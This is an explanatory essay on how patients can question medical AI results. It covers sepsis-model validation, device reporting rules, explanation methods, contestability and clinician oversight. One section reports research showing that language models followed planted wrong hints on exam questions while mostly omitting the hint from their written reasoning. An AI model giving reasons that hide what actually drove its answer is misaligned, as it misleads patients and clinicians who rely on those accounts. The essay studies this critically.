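In 2021, Wong, Otles and colleagues published the best-known outside test, *External validation of a widely implemented proprietary sepsis prediction model in hospitalized patients*. The model missed 67% of patients with sepsis while raising alerts for 18% of all hospitalised patients, according to *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* (Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues, 2026). *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that the model's AUROC ranged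 from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83 across several outside tests. One likely problem was that the model used antibiotics as an input. Doctors who order antibiotics often already suspect an infection, so the score could rise too late to be useful.

Epic released a second version in 2022, which hospitals can adjust using records of their own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four American health systems. It did better than the first version at every site, but its performance varied a good deal between them. To compare the sites fairly, the researchers set the threshold at each one to catch 60% of sepsis cases.

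| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score at which the model caught 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Flagged patients who developed sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases left out of the test | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |

A patient with a score of 20 would be above the threshold in Michigan and below the thresholds at the other three. A score means little without the local threshold, and a hospital can't use another hospital's results to defend its own decision.

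As the last row of the table shows, the researchers followed Epic's advice and left out people who developed sepsis in the first hour. The model is unreliable during that hour if the patient has no blood count yet. The published figures may therefore not cover someone who was already septic on arrival.

Figures for alerts also depend on the period researchers use. Staff would have to assess between four and eight high scores for each one that correctly predicted sepsis over a whole hospital stay, but between 24 and 69 for each one that correctly predicted it within the next four hours. A hospital could quote either range for the same model, so a patient should ask what period a figure covers.

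The definition of sepsis was also imperfect because it counted patients as cases only if doctors had taken a culture and given antibiotics, so it missed any sepsis that nobody treated. An alert might also prompt a doctor to order both, which would make the alert look correct. Recorded sepsis rates stayed about the same after hospitals switched models, which suggests that the switch had little effect of this kind. The researchers did not measure whether the new model saved lives.

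In the 2026 study, the first version of Epic's sepsis model had an AUROC between 0.65 and 0.84. According to Epic, more than 100 organisations still used that version in August 2025, while 95 organisations with 731 hospitals used the second. A patient who asks only whether the hospital uses "Epic's sepsis model" could therefore look up the results for the wrong version.

In Epic's own tests, the second version's AUROC was 0.83 to 0.86, close to what Wong and colleagues found. But *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* combined outside tests of five kinds of Epic model, including ones that predict readmission and missed appointments, and found lower and more variable AUROCs than the company had reported.

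### Calibration and drift

In their ninth item, Ploug and Holm ask for alternative diagnoses with their probabilities. Those probabilities help only if the system is well calibrated, meaning that about 10 of every 100 patients given a 10% risk have the disease. A system can rank patients in the right order and still be badly calibrated. Halving every risk estimate, for example, would leave its AUROC unchanged but falsely reassure every patient.

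Moving a system to a new clinic is a common way to spoil its calibration. Suppose the developer calibrated DermSort where 5% of patients had cancer, and a specialist clinic uses it where 20% do. If cancers and harmless lesions look the same in both places, a lesion that the system gives a 2% risk would have a risk of about 9%. The clinic would be giving patients the wrong number even though the developer's test report contained no error.

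The same software's accuracy can also drift as patients, cameras or medical practice change. Solaiman (2025) adds in *From Bench to Bedside* that some systems keep learning from new data, so their answers can change after a regulator has approved them. Ploug and Holm think patients could still contest such a system if the clinic tells them how it performed when it was introduced and in its most recent test.

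Joan's clinic can check for drift only if it finds out what happened to the people it cleared. If sensitivity is 95%, the clinic should expect about four of every 1,000 people it clears in a year to have cancer. If sensitivity is 80%, it should expect about 15. It may not hear about any of them if they go elsewhere when their lesions get worse. A lack of complaints is therefore weak evidence that the clinic is missing few cancers, and Joan should ask whether it checks its cleared patients against later biopsy results or a cancer registry.

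### When equally good systems disagree

Two systems with identical test results can give Joan opposite ratings. Suppose a rival to DermSort also has 95% sensitivity and 70% specificity. Among 10,000 people, 500 of whom have cancer, each system would miss 25 cancers and wrongly flag 2,850 healthy people, but not necessarily the same people. If their mistakes never overlapped, their ratings would differ for 50 people with cancer and 5,700 without it, more than half of the total. If their mistakes were unrelated, their ratings would still differ for roughly 4,000 people.

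In *Clinical prediction models and the multiverse of madness*, Riley, Pate and colleagues (2023) explain that a developer who used the same method on a different sample of the same size from the same population could end up with a very different model. One patient's estimated risk may vary greatly between these models, especially if the samples are small. The patient sees a single percentage and cannot tell whether other, equally defensible models would give a similar figure.

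Developers can test for this by rebuilding the model many times from reshuffled versions of their data and recording how much each patient's result changes. Joan could ask whether DermSort's developer has done so, and whether her score was close to the threshold. If a small change in the training data could have changed her result from "low risk" to "refer", the clinic has little reason to treat the label as settled. But when two systems with the same average accuracy disagree, neither the disagreement nor the average shows which is right, so somebody has to examine the lesion.

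### How much developers publish

Patients often can't get the figures for these calculations. The FDA publishes a summary of the evidence for each device it authorises. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* (Lin, Jain and colleagues, 2025) reviews the summaries for 691 AI devices the agency had cleared by July 2023.

| Information in the summary | Devices, out of 691 |
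|---|---|
| Sample size | 323 (47%) |
| Number of test sites | 127 (18%) |
| Sensitivity | 166 (24%) |
| Specificity | 152 (22%) |
| Positive predictive value | 43 (6%) |
| Negative predictive value | 36 (5%) |
| Demographic characteristics of the people tested | 31 (4%) |
| Any assessment of bias | 60 (9%) |

Where the summaries gave a sample size, the median was 300. Only one of the 691 reported an assessment by skin tone. Reporting is somewhat better than these figures suggest, because the list includes scanners with AI features that don't diagnose anything, and sensitivity may not apply to those. But a patient assessed by one of the diagnostic devices would still often find no performance figure for it.

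Reporting for newer devices is only a little better. Of the 168 devices that the FDA authorised in 2024, fewer than one in five had a summary with complete sensitivity and specificity figures, and 15.5% reported race or ethnicity, according to *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration*. About one in six disclosed a plan, agreed with the agency in advance, for changing the software after authorisation. For the rest, a patient can't tell from the summary whether the developer had such a plan.

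Evidence that a device improves patients' health is rarer still. Abulibdeh and colleagues examined all 1,357 AI devices that the FDA had authorised by 5 December 2025 and could link only 34 to registered trials. Three of those trials had a main outcome that mattered directly to patients, such as death or serious illness. The researchers found the trials through links in FDA documents, so they could have missed independent studies. Most devices reach the market through the 510(k) route, which requires the developer to show that a device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. Showing this often doesn't require a new clinical trial.

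European patients have even less public information to read. EU device law has no standard performance measures for AI and no specific guidance on testing it with independent data, according to *Data-driven medical devices and the EU MDR*. In *A trustworthy AI reality-check*, Fehr, Citro and colleagues (2024) scored the public documents for 14 radiology products certified for sale in Europe against a transparency checklist. The median score was 29% and the highest was 61%. The documents had large gaps in their information about training data and the products' limitations.

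Japan's regulator publishes documents that contain just as little information about patients. *Scoping review of regulatory transparency in AI-based radiology software* covers 20 approved products, and none of their documents gave the age, sex and ethnicity of the people whose scans the developer used to test the software on its own. Sixteen gave only the number of cases. One document is more useful because it breaks down a lung program's results by scanner maker, with sensitivity for nodules between 65% and 69% on four brands. A patient scanned on one of those machines could look up the relevant figure.

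### Rules on performance information

American rules on this information are about to weaken. Under a federal rule called HTI-1, developers of certified health-record software have had to provide 31 "source attributes" for each predictive tool they supply, such as a sepsis alert. These include the tool's intended use, the data behind it, its performance and how the developer tested it. HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) explains that users must be able to reach a plain-language description from within the software. Because the users are hospitals and their staff, patients never had a direct right to see this description, but a hospital could look up the answer when a patient asked.

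The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), which certifies the software, then proposed in *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* to remove 34 of the programme's 60 certification criteria and all the requirements for these AI "model cards". The final rule, HTI-5, removes only 14 criteria, according to Vaidya (2026) in *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule*. But it still removes the model card requirements, as Pennic (2026) confirms in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*. The rule takes effect on 28 December 2026, according to the Government Accountability Office's report to Congress, *Department of Health and Human Services*.

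Nonalgorithmic's blog post *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) sets out ONC's reasons for the change: clinicians rarely opened the cards while treating patients, compliance discouraged investment, and the safety of algorithms was a matter for the FDA and the federal rule against discrimination. A large majority of public commenters opposed the removal, and some replied that the people who really read the cards were the hospital teams that buy software and check its safety.

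The commenters have the better argument about complaints. A patient usually challenges a result after treatment, when someone has time to read a model card, so the card can help even if a doctor on a night shift didn't read it. The other two bodies can't fully replace this information, because many prediction tools in health records fall outside FDA review and the discrimination rule doesn't require developers to publish error rates. After 28 December, a hospital that wants this information will have to require it in its contracts. Patients treated before then can ask whether the hospital saved a copy of the model card.

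DermSort would probably fall under the FDA's rules because it analyses a medical image. In 2025 the agency issued draft guidance on AI devices. Solaiman describes it as covering performance testing and plans to detect drift after a product goes on sale. The draft also encourages developers to put a model card in their labelling, but FDA guidance only makes recommendations, so a developer can legally leave the card out.

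*Guiding AI in radiology* explains that Article 13 of the EU's AI Act will require developers of high-risk systems to give hospitals and clinics instructions that include the system's expected accuracy and known limitations. For AI in medical devices, this duty also starts in August 2028. It was postponed in July 2026, according to *Explainable AI in Healthcare*. The instructions go to the clinic, so Joan would still have to ask for them.

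The EU's public databases are more useful for identifying a product than for judging it. Joan can look up DermSort's manufacturer and risk class in EUDAMED, the database of medical devices. But EU law requires a public summary of clinical performance only for implants and class III devices, the highest-risk class. Diagnostic software belongs in class III if its errors could cause death or irreversible harm, and a missed melanoma can cause both. If DermSort is in a lower class, Joan can ask the clinic why, and she will need to get the error rates from the clinic or the developer.

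## Getting an explanation of an individual result

Even if a trial shows that DermSort finds most melanomas, Joan can't learn from it why the software rated her own lesion low risk. Three of Ploug and Holm's thirteen items concern an individual result: the input data that mattered most (item 8), the alternatives with their probabilities (item 9) and the conditions for reconsidering (item 10).

Item 9 is usually the easiest to supply, because many image classifiers already calculate a probability for each diagnosis on a fixed list. DermSort's probabilities might be 91% for a harmless mole, 8% for another harmless growth and 1% for melanoma. The screen may show only "low risk", but the developer can usually retrieve the numbers, and Joan could then see how close her result was to the threshold. She couldn't use them to detect a disease that the developer left off the list, because the percentages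 always add up to 100 across the listed diagnoses.

Item 10 needs two answers. The first is which change in the data would have changed DermSort's rating. The second is which change in the lesion, such as growth or bleeding, means Joan should come back. A dermatologist has to give the second answer, because DermSort has no input for growth or bleeding.

Item 8 is the hardest, because the network is a black box.

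### Four ways to explain Joan's rating

Suppose the nurse marked the lesion by putting a coloured sticker beside it, and such stickers appeared mostly beside harmless moles in DermSort's training pictures. The sticker might then lower the score, although it has nothing to do with cancer.

Feature attribution estimates how much each part of the input raised or lowered the score. A common method, LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations), works like this:

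1. Divide the photograph into patches, such as the lesion's centre, its border and the sticker.
2. Make hundreds of copies with different patches greyed out.
3. Run DermSort on every copy and record the melanoma score.
4. Fit a simple formula to the results, giving more weight to copies that closely resemble the original.

With three patches, the formula might be:

melanoma score (%) = 3 + 1 (if the centre is visible) + 1 (if the border is visible) − 4 (if the sticker is visible)

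With everything visible, the formula gives 1%, below a referral threshold of 3%. Without the sticker it gives 5%, so Joan has a strong complaint. But the formula only approximates the network. *The role of explainability in AI-supported medical decision-making* (Gerdes, 2024) repeats the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin's point that such "explanations must be wrong", because an explanation that fitted the model perfectly would be identical to it. The clinic should therefore check the result by cropping out the sticker and running DermSort again.

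A heat map colours the photograph according to how much each area affected the result. One method works backwards from the score through the network's layers, dividing the score among the pixels. A bright patch over the sticker would expose the fault. If the lesion itself is bright, Joan learns little, because the map doesn't show whether the network responded to the colour, the border or a blur, and a wrong rating can produce the same map as a right one.

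A counterfactual explanation states which change in the input would have changed the output. A program tries altered versions of the input, keeps those that cross the threshold and usually reports the one closest to the original. If Joan is 63 but the clinic recorded 36, the explanation "If you had been 63, the system would have recommended referral" would alert her to the error at once. The method works less well on photographs, because alterations too small to see can sometimes change a network's rating.

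Language models can write out their reasons. If the clinic used one in place of DermSort, it might write that the lesion has an even border and hasn't changed. Joan could check both statements, and she would learn from the second that nobody passed on what she told the nurse. If the clinic used a language model only to write a letter about DermSort's score, the letter could sound just as convincing but have no connection to how DermSort calculated the score.

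| Error | Feature attribution | Heat map | Counterfactual | Written reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The clinic recorded the wrong age | Only if it lists the age used | No | Yes, if it mentions age | Yes, if they mention age |
| The sticker lowered the score | Yes | Yes | Yes, if it tests the picture without the sticker | Unlikely |
| Dermatologists mislabelled the training pictures | No | No | No | No |
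| Nobody entered the lesion's growth | No | No | No | Only if they say the lesion hasn't changed |

None of these methods can reveal bad labels in the training data, because the network may be responding to real features of the lesion. If dermatologists labelled melanomas like Joan's as harmless, an explanation could correctly show that her lesion's colour and border led to the low rating, without giving her any sign that the rating was wrong.

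### Do written reasons reflect how a model reached its answer?

The reasoning a medical AI writes out may not show how it reached its answer, though a patient will naturally assume it does if the argument is clear and sensible. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) warn against this assumption in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*. They call written reasoning faithful only if it identifies every factor that mattered to the answer and correctly describes how those factors led to it. Of the 35 medical AI papers in their sample, 14 relied on written reasoning to explain how the model worked.

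*Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) tested ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini Pro 2.5 on 100 medical exam questions. For each step of its reasoning, the model had to quote the part of the question it relied on. The researchers then blacked out one quoted part at a time and asked again. The answer changed only about 10% of the time. In a separate test, they added a hint pointing to a wrong option, and the models chose that option in 74–85% of cases. Claude mentioned the hint about half the time, while the other two almost never did.

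Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, ran a similar removal test on six models. Removing a clinical concept that a model had cited changed its answer 23.3% of the time. The rate was 21.2% when the original answer was correct and 39.8% when it was wrong, so a correct answer is no evidence that the stated reasons produced it.

Removal tests probably make the models look worse than they are. A case can contain several signs of the same disease, and removing one may leave the answer unchanged even if the model used them all. The false hints are more worrying, because a model that follows a hint and then gives only medical reasons has left out what changed its answer. In a hospital, the hint could be a mistaken diagnosis that an earlier doctor recorded.

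Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, reply that any short account leaves things out, so failing to mention a hint doesn't prove the reasoning unfaithful. When they gave models more room to reason, the share that mentioned the hint rose to as much as 90% in some settings. Afolabi and colleagues allowed at most five steps in their removal test and capped Claude's answers at 300 tokens (words or parts of words), yet Claude disclosed the hint most often. An omission made for brevity can still harm a patient if it hides something she would have challenged.

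In *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning*, Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026) changed clinically important words in exam questions. For the 11 models whose reasoning they could read, 72.9% of these edits neither appeared in the reasoning nor changed the answer. One model, asked how to prevent chronic mountain sickness, still wrote about the acute kind. Two clinicians checked 197 edited questions and found the original answer still defensible in 98.5% of them, so keeping the same answer was usually reasonable. It is more worrying that the reasoning so often failed to mention the edit. Most of these models were small, and far stronger ones are now available.

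*Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026) reports a favourable result. Across ten models and 3,033 combinations of model and case, models that scored well on a diagnosis nearly always scored well on their reasoning too (a correlation of 0.85). But these scores measure the quality of the reasoning, and a model can give good reasoning that didn't produce its answer. According to *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026), nobody has yet tested faithfulness on free-text cases that follow a patient over time, which is what hospital records look like.

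Joan should therefore treat written reasons as claims to check. She can compare them with the facts and ask the clinic to change the fact that supposedly decided her case and run the model again.

### "Why this and not that?"

Even a faithful explanation may not answer the patient's question. In *The Limits of Explainability in Health AI*, Ploug and Holm (2025) list questions patients are likely to ask a doctor who has used AI. Patients may want to know which alternatives the doctor considered, why the doctor followed the AI's advice, or why a neighbour with the same symptoms got a different diagnosis. They may also wonder how certain the diagnosis is, be surprised by it, or suspect that something went wrong.

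Many of these questions have the form "why X and not Y?" Doctors can often answer them because they diagnose by comparing possible explanations of a patient's signs and symptoms and choosing the best one. Ploug and Holm point out that most AI systems go from the data to a label without this comparison. If Joan asks why her lesion is a mole and not a melanoma, telling her that the border and colour mattered most does not answer her question. That reply is also already a simplification, and the clinician who passes it on will probably simplify it further.

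Their argument works well against feature lists and heat maps. It is less fair to LIME, which they describe as explaining a system in general, although it fits a separate formula around each case. They also leave out counterfactuals, which do compare two outcomes. But a counterfactual only shows Joan where the software draws the line between "low risk" and "refer". She wants to know whether the medical evidence supports her result, and answering that requires someone who knows dermatology.

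General explanations can occasionally expose an individual error. Ploug and Holm imagine a patient who learns that a certain test result is important to the system's output and knows that she never had the test. At that point she needs someone to look into her case rather than a better explanation.

### When an explanation gives grounds to contest

Two philosophical papers from 2026 examine what an explanation must show to justify reopening a decision. In *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, Huang and Grote (2026) define contestability as giving people information they can use to demand that a decision be revoked, which includes having it reviewed, corrected or rerun. They require only evidence of a serious possibility of error, which is enough to trigger a review but may not be enough to overturn the decision.

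By this standard, a counterfactual gives grounds to contest a result if the feature it changes should not have counted. The sticker is a clear example of such a feature, as race would be in hiring.

A counterfactual can also show that a generally sound pattern doesn't fit the patient. Huang and Grote imagine Yaojun, a vegan whom a hospital's model rates at high risk of chronic fatigue. According to the counterfactual, he would have been at lower risk if he weren't vegan, presumably because vegan diets can be low in iron. But Yaojun has thalassaemia, an inherited blood disorder that tends to cause excess iron, so he can argue that the pattern doesn't apply to him. Thalassaemia itself often causes anaemia and tiredness, though, which weakens the example. Yaojun has undermined the apparent reason for the prediction, but the prediction could still be right, so his objection justifies reviewing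 the result but not overturning it.

Huang and Grote think counterfactuals are an inefficient way to find errors in a patient's data, because the patient would have to be lucky enough to receive the one that mentions the wrong entry. Showing patients their data is simpler and catches more errors.

Luck matters because many counterfactuals are true of any one decision. A clinic could tell Joan that a larger lesion would have led to a referral and never mention the sticker. Providing a counterfactual for every combination of suspect features isn't practical, because three features have seven combinations and ten have 1,023. Huang and Grote would instead let people choose a limited number of changes to test, with help from a case worker who knows the system and the field. They would limit the number because unlimited queries could let someone reconstruct the model or infer private information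 from it.

Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, set a stricter test by asking what should lead a decision-maker, by its own standards, to reverse a decision. On their account, a decision can be wrong about the facts, as when a clinic clears Joan and she has melanoma. It can also be wrong on the evidence, if the true risk among people whose photographs and ages match hers is above the clinic's threshold but the software estimates that it is below.

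They prove that LIME and counterfactuals cannot establish either kind of error, even when combined with sound human intuitions. The same is true of Anchors, a method that finds conditions under which the output almost never changes. All three can show only that the system goes wrong somewhere near the patient's case.

An example adapted from theirs shows why. Suppose a number from 0 to 1 measures how irregular a lesion is, the true risk of cancer equals that number, and the clinic refers anyone whose estimated risk is above 0.5. For lesions in the lower half of the scale, the software mistakenly estimates the risk as double the number. Joan's lesion measures 0.20, so the software estimates a risk of 0.40 and clears her. Another patient's nearly identical lesion measures 0.26, so the software estimates a risk of 0.52 and that patient is referred. Joan can fairly object that two such similar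 lesions should get the same result, and she has found a mistake, but it is the other patient's referral. Her true risk is only 0.20, so clearing her was right by the clinic's standard.

Freiesleben and colleagues describe three kinds of evidence that can justify reversing a result. One is evidence that the input data was wrong. If Joan proves her real age and the corrected input changes the output, the clinic can't defend the old result without questioning its own software.

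Another is the disagreement that can appear between equally good models when a developer rebuilds a system many times. If 70 of 100 versions clear Joan and 30 refer her, at least 30 are wrong about her, whichever answer is right. A version picked at random therefore has at least a 30% chance of being wrong about her.

The last is overruling evidence, meaning relevant information the system never received, such as the growth of Joan's lesion. In support, Freiesleben and colleagues prove that giving an ideal predictor more information never increases its average number of mistakes. The proof treats a missed cancer and a false alarm as equally bad, which suits a threshold of 50%. At a threshold of 3%, extra information could increase the total number of mistakes by adding false alarms. The argument still works if a missed cancer counts about 32 times as much as a false alarm, as a 3% threshold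 implies.

Neither paper tests its proposals on real patients. They also conflict less than they seem to, because Freiesleben and colleagues are concerned with reversing a decision and Huang and Grote with getting a review. If removing the sticker changes Joan's rating, this doesn't prove that she has cancer, but she is only asking for an examination. She could write:

> Please run DermSort again on my photograph with the sticker cropped out and my age corrected to 63. Please send me the score from each run, the referral threshold, and the probability of each diagnosis on the system's list. Please also ask a dermatologist to examine the lesion.

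Freiesleben and colleagues argue that the GDPR may already entitle people to this kind of evidence when a decision is solely automated. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2025 on part of what such an explanation must contain. Freiesleben and colleagues acknowledge that providing the evidence could be expensive and could expose trade secrets, but they argue that an organisation unable to support a challenge should perhaps not automate the decision.

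### Explanation or validation?

Like the reliabilists, some researchers would rather hospitals put their effort into testing. Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam argued for this in 2021 in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care*. Gerdes quotes the view that "reliable and experimentally confirmed performance" justifies using a black box, and "just-so rationalisations" do not. On this view, explanation methods can help developers audit a model but may mislead people at the bedside.

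Gerdes thinks hospitals need both thorough testing and approximate explanations, and uses a case from Bjerring and Busch to show why. In it, a system with proven accuracy ranks the treatments for a woman with breast cancer and recommends removing both breasts, but nobody can explain why. Her doctor can't justify the recommendation or relate it to what matters to her, so she can't give informed consent. In *Human-Centered AI in Healthcare*, Gerdes warns that this could become "double paternalism", in which the doctor defers to the machine and the patient defers to the doctor.

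The patient in this case needs reasons, but the case doesn't show that current explanation methods can supply them. A list of weighted features wouldn't tell her how likely the cancer is to return after each treatment, but good trial results would. This favours the validation side.

Trials can't catch a mistake in one patient's data, and the criticism that explanations mislead applies to some methods more than others. LIME and heat maps approximate the network, and written reasons may have little to do with how it reached its result, but a rerun uses the system itself. If the developer has locked the software so that it no longer learns, the same input always gives the same output, so any difference in the result must come from the change to the input. A hospital that distrusts heat maps can still give Joan a rerun.

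Gerdes accepts less explanation when the stakes are low, as with a Danish hospital's software for scoring knee osteoarthritis. That seems right as long as the hospital judges the stakes by the harm a mistake could do, even when the task is routine.

Gerdes also doubts that Ploug and Holm's list suits patients, because even those who understand data science may lack the medical knowledge to judge how developers prepared the training data. This is a fair criticism of the items on training and testing, but it applies less to a rerun, since Joan needs no expertise to understand that the rating changed when the clinic removed the sticker.

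### Systems built from arguments

Some researchers want to build systems whose reasoning patients and doctors can challenge directly. *Argumentative Human-AI Decision-Making* (Vasileiou, Rago and colleagues, 2026) describes a design in which a language model proposes arguments, links each one to its source text, and marks which ones support or attack each other. A separate program, called a solver, then applies fixed rules to determine which arguments to accept.

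In the simplest version, an argument stands if every argument attacking it has fallen, and it falls if an argument that stands attacks it. Joan's case might begin with one argument:

- **A:** The photograph shows an even border and colour, so the clinic can discharge her.

Nothing attacks A, so it stands. Joan then objects:

- **B:** The lesion has grown, so the photograph isn't enough to rule out melanoma.

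Nothing attacks B, so B stands, A falls and the case for discharge goes with it. The clinic might answer:

- **C:** A photograph from last year shows the lesion at the same size.

C attacks B. If Joan has no reply, C stands, B falls and A stands again. If she can show that last year's photograph is of a different mole, C falls and the discharge again loses its support.

Other versions give each argument a strength between 0 and 1. Under one common rule, if an argument starts at 0.8, an attack of strength 0.6 would reduce it to 0.8 × (1 − 0.6) = 0.32. Joan could then also object to the starting strengths, since someone has to choose them.

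This design avoids one weakness of the other methods, because the solver calculates the conclusion from the arguments shown. Those arguments may still include an invented fact or leave out an important objection, and the design doesn't explain why the language model produced them and not others.

There is little medical evidence. Vasileiou and colleagues point to ArgMed-Agents, a system that organises clinical discussions between language models into arguments, but they describe its use in negotiating treatment as a future possibility. They want tests of whether people make fewer errors when working with such systems, and whether checking the arguments takes longer than deciding without them. In their medical examples, physicians raise the objections. For Joan to benefit, the clinic would have to let her enter her own objections or require a clinician to enter them for her.

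## Establishing what the AI decided and what the clinician decided

Suppose Dr Patel signed Joan's discharge letter. Dr Patel may have studied the photograph and reached the same conclusion as DermSort, or may have approved forty ratings in a row without opening a picture. Items 11 and 12 on Ploug and Holm's list are meant to let Joan find out which happened. This also affects her legal position, because some rights apply only to solely automated decisions.

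### Five ways to divide the work

An AI system might decide only how soon a patient is seen. *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* (The Express Tribune, 2026) reports that Microsoft's researchers plan to test a diagnostic system on triage in the emergency waiting rooms of Beth Israel Deaconess, a Boston hospital. If such a system puts a patient too far down the list, she can object to the delay even if she is later diagnosed correctly, and she can ask whether anyone checked on her while she waited.

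In other clinics, AI reads a scan before any clinician does. In MASAI, a Swedish trial with about 106,000 women, software scored each mammogram, and the score determined whether one radiologist or two would read it. According to results published in *The Lancet* in 2026, 1.55 of every 1,000 women screened this way had a cancer diagnosed between screenings, compared with 1.76 when two radiologists read every scan without AI. A woman whose cancer went unnoticed could still ask why only one radiologist read her scan, and whether a low score made that radiologist less careful.

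AI can also check a scan after the clinician has read it. In a German screening study by Eisemann and colleagues (2025), radiologists got an alert when they marked as normal a scan that the software had rated highly suspicious. The alerts led to 204 cancer diagnoses. When AI is used this way, a patient could object that the radiologist dismissed an alert without good reason, or read the scan hastily because they expected the software to catch any mistake.

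A clinician may instead sign off the AI's result. *Human-in-the-Loop Artificial Intelligence* describes PI-RADSAI, a system that assesses prostate MRI scans. Radiologists can confirm, change or reject its assessment, using information about the patient that the software doesn't have. The obvious objection for a patient to raise is that the radiologist confirmed the result without properly checking it.

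Finally, AI may act alone. *The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine* (Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma, 2026) gives software that detects diabetic eye disease as a rare example of a system whose output can stand on its own. In January 2026, Utah began a pilot of prescription renewal by AI with the company Doctronic. Patients with long-term conditions answer the software's questions about their health, and it can renew about 190 common drugs, but not opioid painkillers. Under the pilot's original terms, physicians check the first 250 renewals in each class of drug, after which the software can renew without waiting for a doctor. A patient might object that the questions did not cover a new side effect, or that she needed a blood test before continuing the drug.

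Participants in *Cautious optimism*, a study of public attitudes, accepted AI acting alone when little was at stake. But a repeat prescription can be riskier than it looks if the patient's kidneys have deteriorated since the last one.

The official arrangement may differ from what happens in practice. Joan's clinic might describe DermSort as "decision support", which suggests that a clinician decides, while the booking system discharges everyone with a low rating. She should ask what happened in her case as well as what the clinic's policy is.

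### Telling judgement from a signature

In 2023 ProPublica reported that doctors at the American insurer Cigna had refused 300,000 payment claims over two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, which is too little time to read a medical file. A computer program had picked out the claims. Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete.

A clinician's presence doesn't amount to oversight, as Yu points out. In *Meaningful oversight of medical AI beyond human in the loop*, van de Sande, Economou-Zavlanos and van Genderen (2026) argue that oversight depends on four conditions: epistemic capacity, cognitive space, decisional authority and intervention effectiveness. Roughly, the clinician must be able to understand the case, have room to think, have the power to decide, and be able to change what happens to the patient. Joan could turn each one into a question:

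| Condition | Joan's question | Where the answer might be |
|---|---|---|
| Epistemic capacity | Could Dr Patel see the photograph and my history, and did Dr Patel know when DermSort is unreliable? | Log of the files opened; training records |
| Cognitive space | How long did Dr Patel spend on my case, and how many others were waiting? | Times of opening and signing; number of ratings signed that hour |
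| Decisional authority | Could Dr Patel refer me without asking a manager? | The clinic's written policy |
| Intervention effectiveness | If Dr Patel had disagreed, would I have got an appointment? | What happened to other patients after a doctor overruled DermSort |

The clinic's record of overruling DermSort is especially informative if it covers enough cases. Suppose a careful doctor would overrule 2% of low-risk ratings, for example because the patient's history is worrying. The chance that such a doctor would overrule none of 50 ratings is 0.98⁵⁰, or 36%, so Joan can learn very little from 50 cases with no overrulings. Over 500 cases the chance falls to about 1 in 24,000, so a doctor who has signed 500 ratings and never disagreed is almost certainly not applying that standard. A high rate of overruling doesn't prove good judgement either, since a doctor who distrusts computers might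 reject correct ratings. The clinic would have to check later diagnoses to find out whether the doctor's decisions or DermSort's ratings were right.

It also matters whether the doctor formed a view before seeing the output. Fogliato and colleagues (2022) gave 19 veterinary radiologists X-rays to read with AI. Those who had to record a provisional answer first were less likely to agree with the AI, whether its advice was right or wrong. They were also less likely to ask a colleague when they disagreed with it. Recording a view first therefore makes a doctor more independent, but it can also make a wrong first impression harder to correct. It also helps Joan, because a note written before the rating appeared is evidence of the doctor's own view.

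She could write:

> Please tell me who reviewed my photograph, when they opened it and when they signed the result. Did they record their own assessment before seeing DermSort's rating? How many low-risk ratings did this clinic's doctors review last year, and how many did they overrule?

European law will eventually make some of these questions easier to ask. *The EU AI Act*, a compliance guide for hospitals, explains that hospitals must name qualified people to supervise each high-risk system, and these people need the authority and technical means to adjust it or switch it off. For most medical devices, these duties start in August 2028. A hospital could formally comply and still give its supervisors too many cases to read.

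### When clinicians follow a wrong answer

Even a doctor who has time and looks at the photograph may be swayed by the rating. In the best-known experiment on this, published in *JAMA* in 2023, Jabbour and colleagues gave 457 American hospital clinicians descriptions of patients with acute breathing failure, including chest X-rays, and asked how likely pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease were. Some cases came with predictions from a standard AI model, and others with predictions from a model the researchers had deliberately biased, for example to diagnose pneumonia in anyone aged 80 or over. Half the clinicians also saw heat maps of the X-rays.

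| What clinicians saw | Change from 73.0% accuracy without AI |
|---|---|
| Standard AI | +2.9 points |
| Standard AI with heat maps | +4.4 points |
| Biased AI | −11.3 points |
| Biased AI with heat maps | −9.1 points |

The heat maps often highlighted areas unrelated to the disease, which should have warned clinicians that the model was biased. But the difference they made was small enough to be due to chance.

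Biased predictions lowered clinicians' accuracy about four times as much as good ones raised it. On these figures, using AI without heat maps would still raise their average accuracy as long as fewer than about one patient in five received a biased prediction (2.9 ÷ 14.2). But the harm would fall on a particular group of patients, who in the pneumonia example would all be old. An old patient could fairly object that the higher average does not help her.

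Language models produce fluent arguments instead of heat maps, and clinicians may find these harder to resist. Qazi and colleagues (2025) tested this with 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training in using AI. Each worked through six cases with advice from ChatGPT-4o. For half the physicians, the researchers had put errors into the advice on three of them. Those physicians scored 73.3% on diagnostic reasoning and the others scored 84.9%, a gap of 14 points after statistical adjustment. They were free to ignore the advice and had learned that such models make mistakes.

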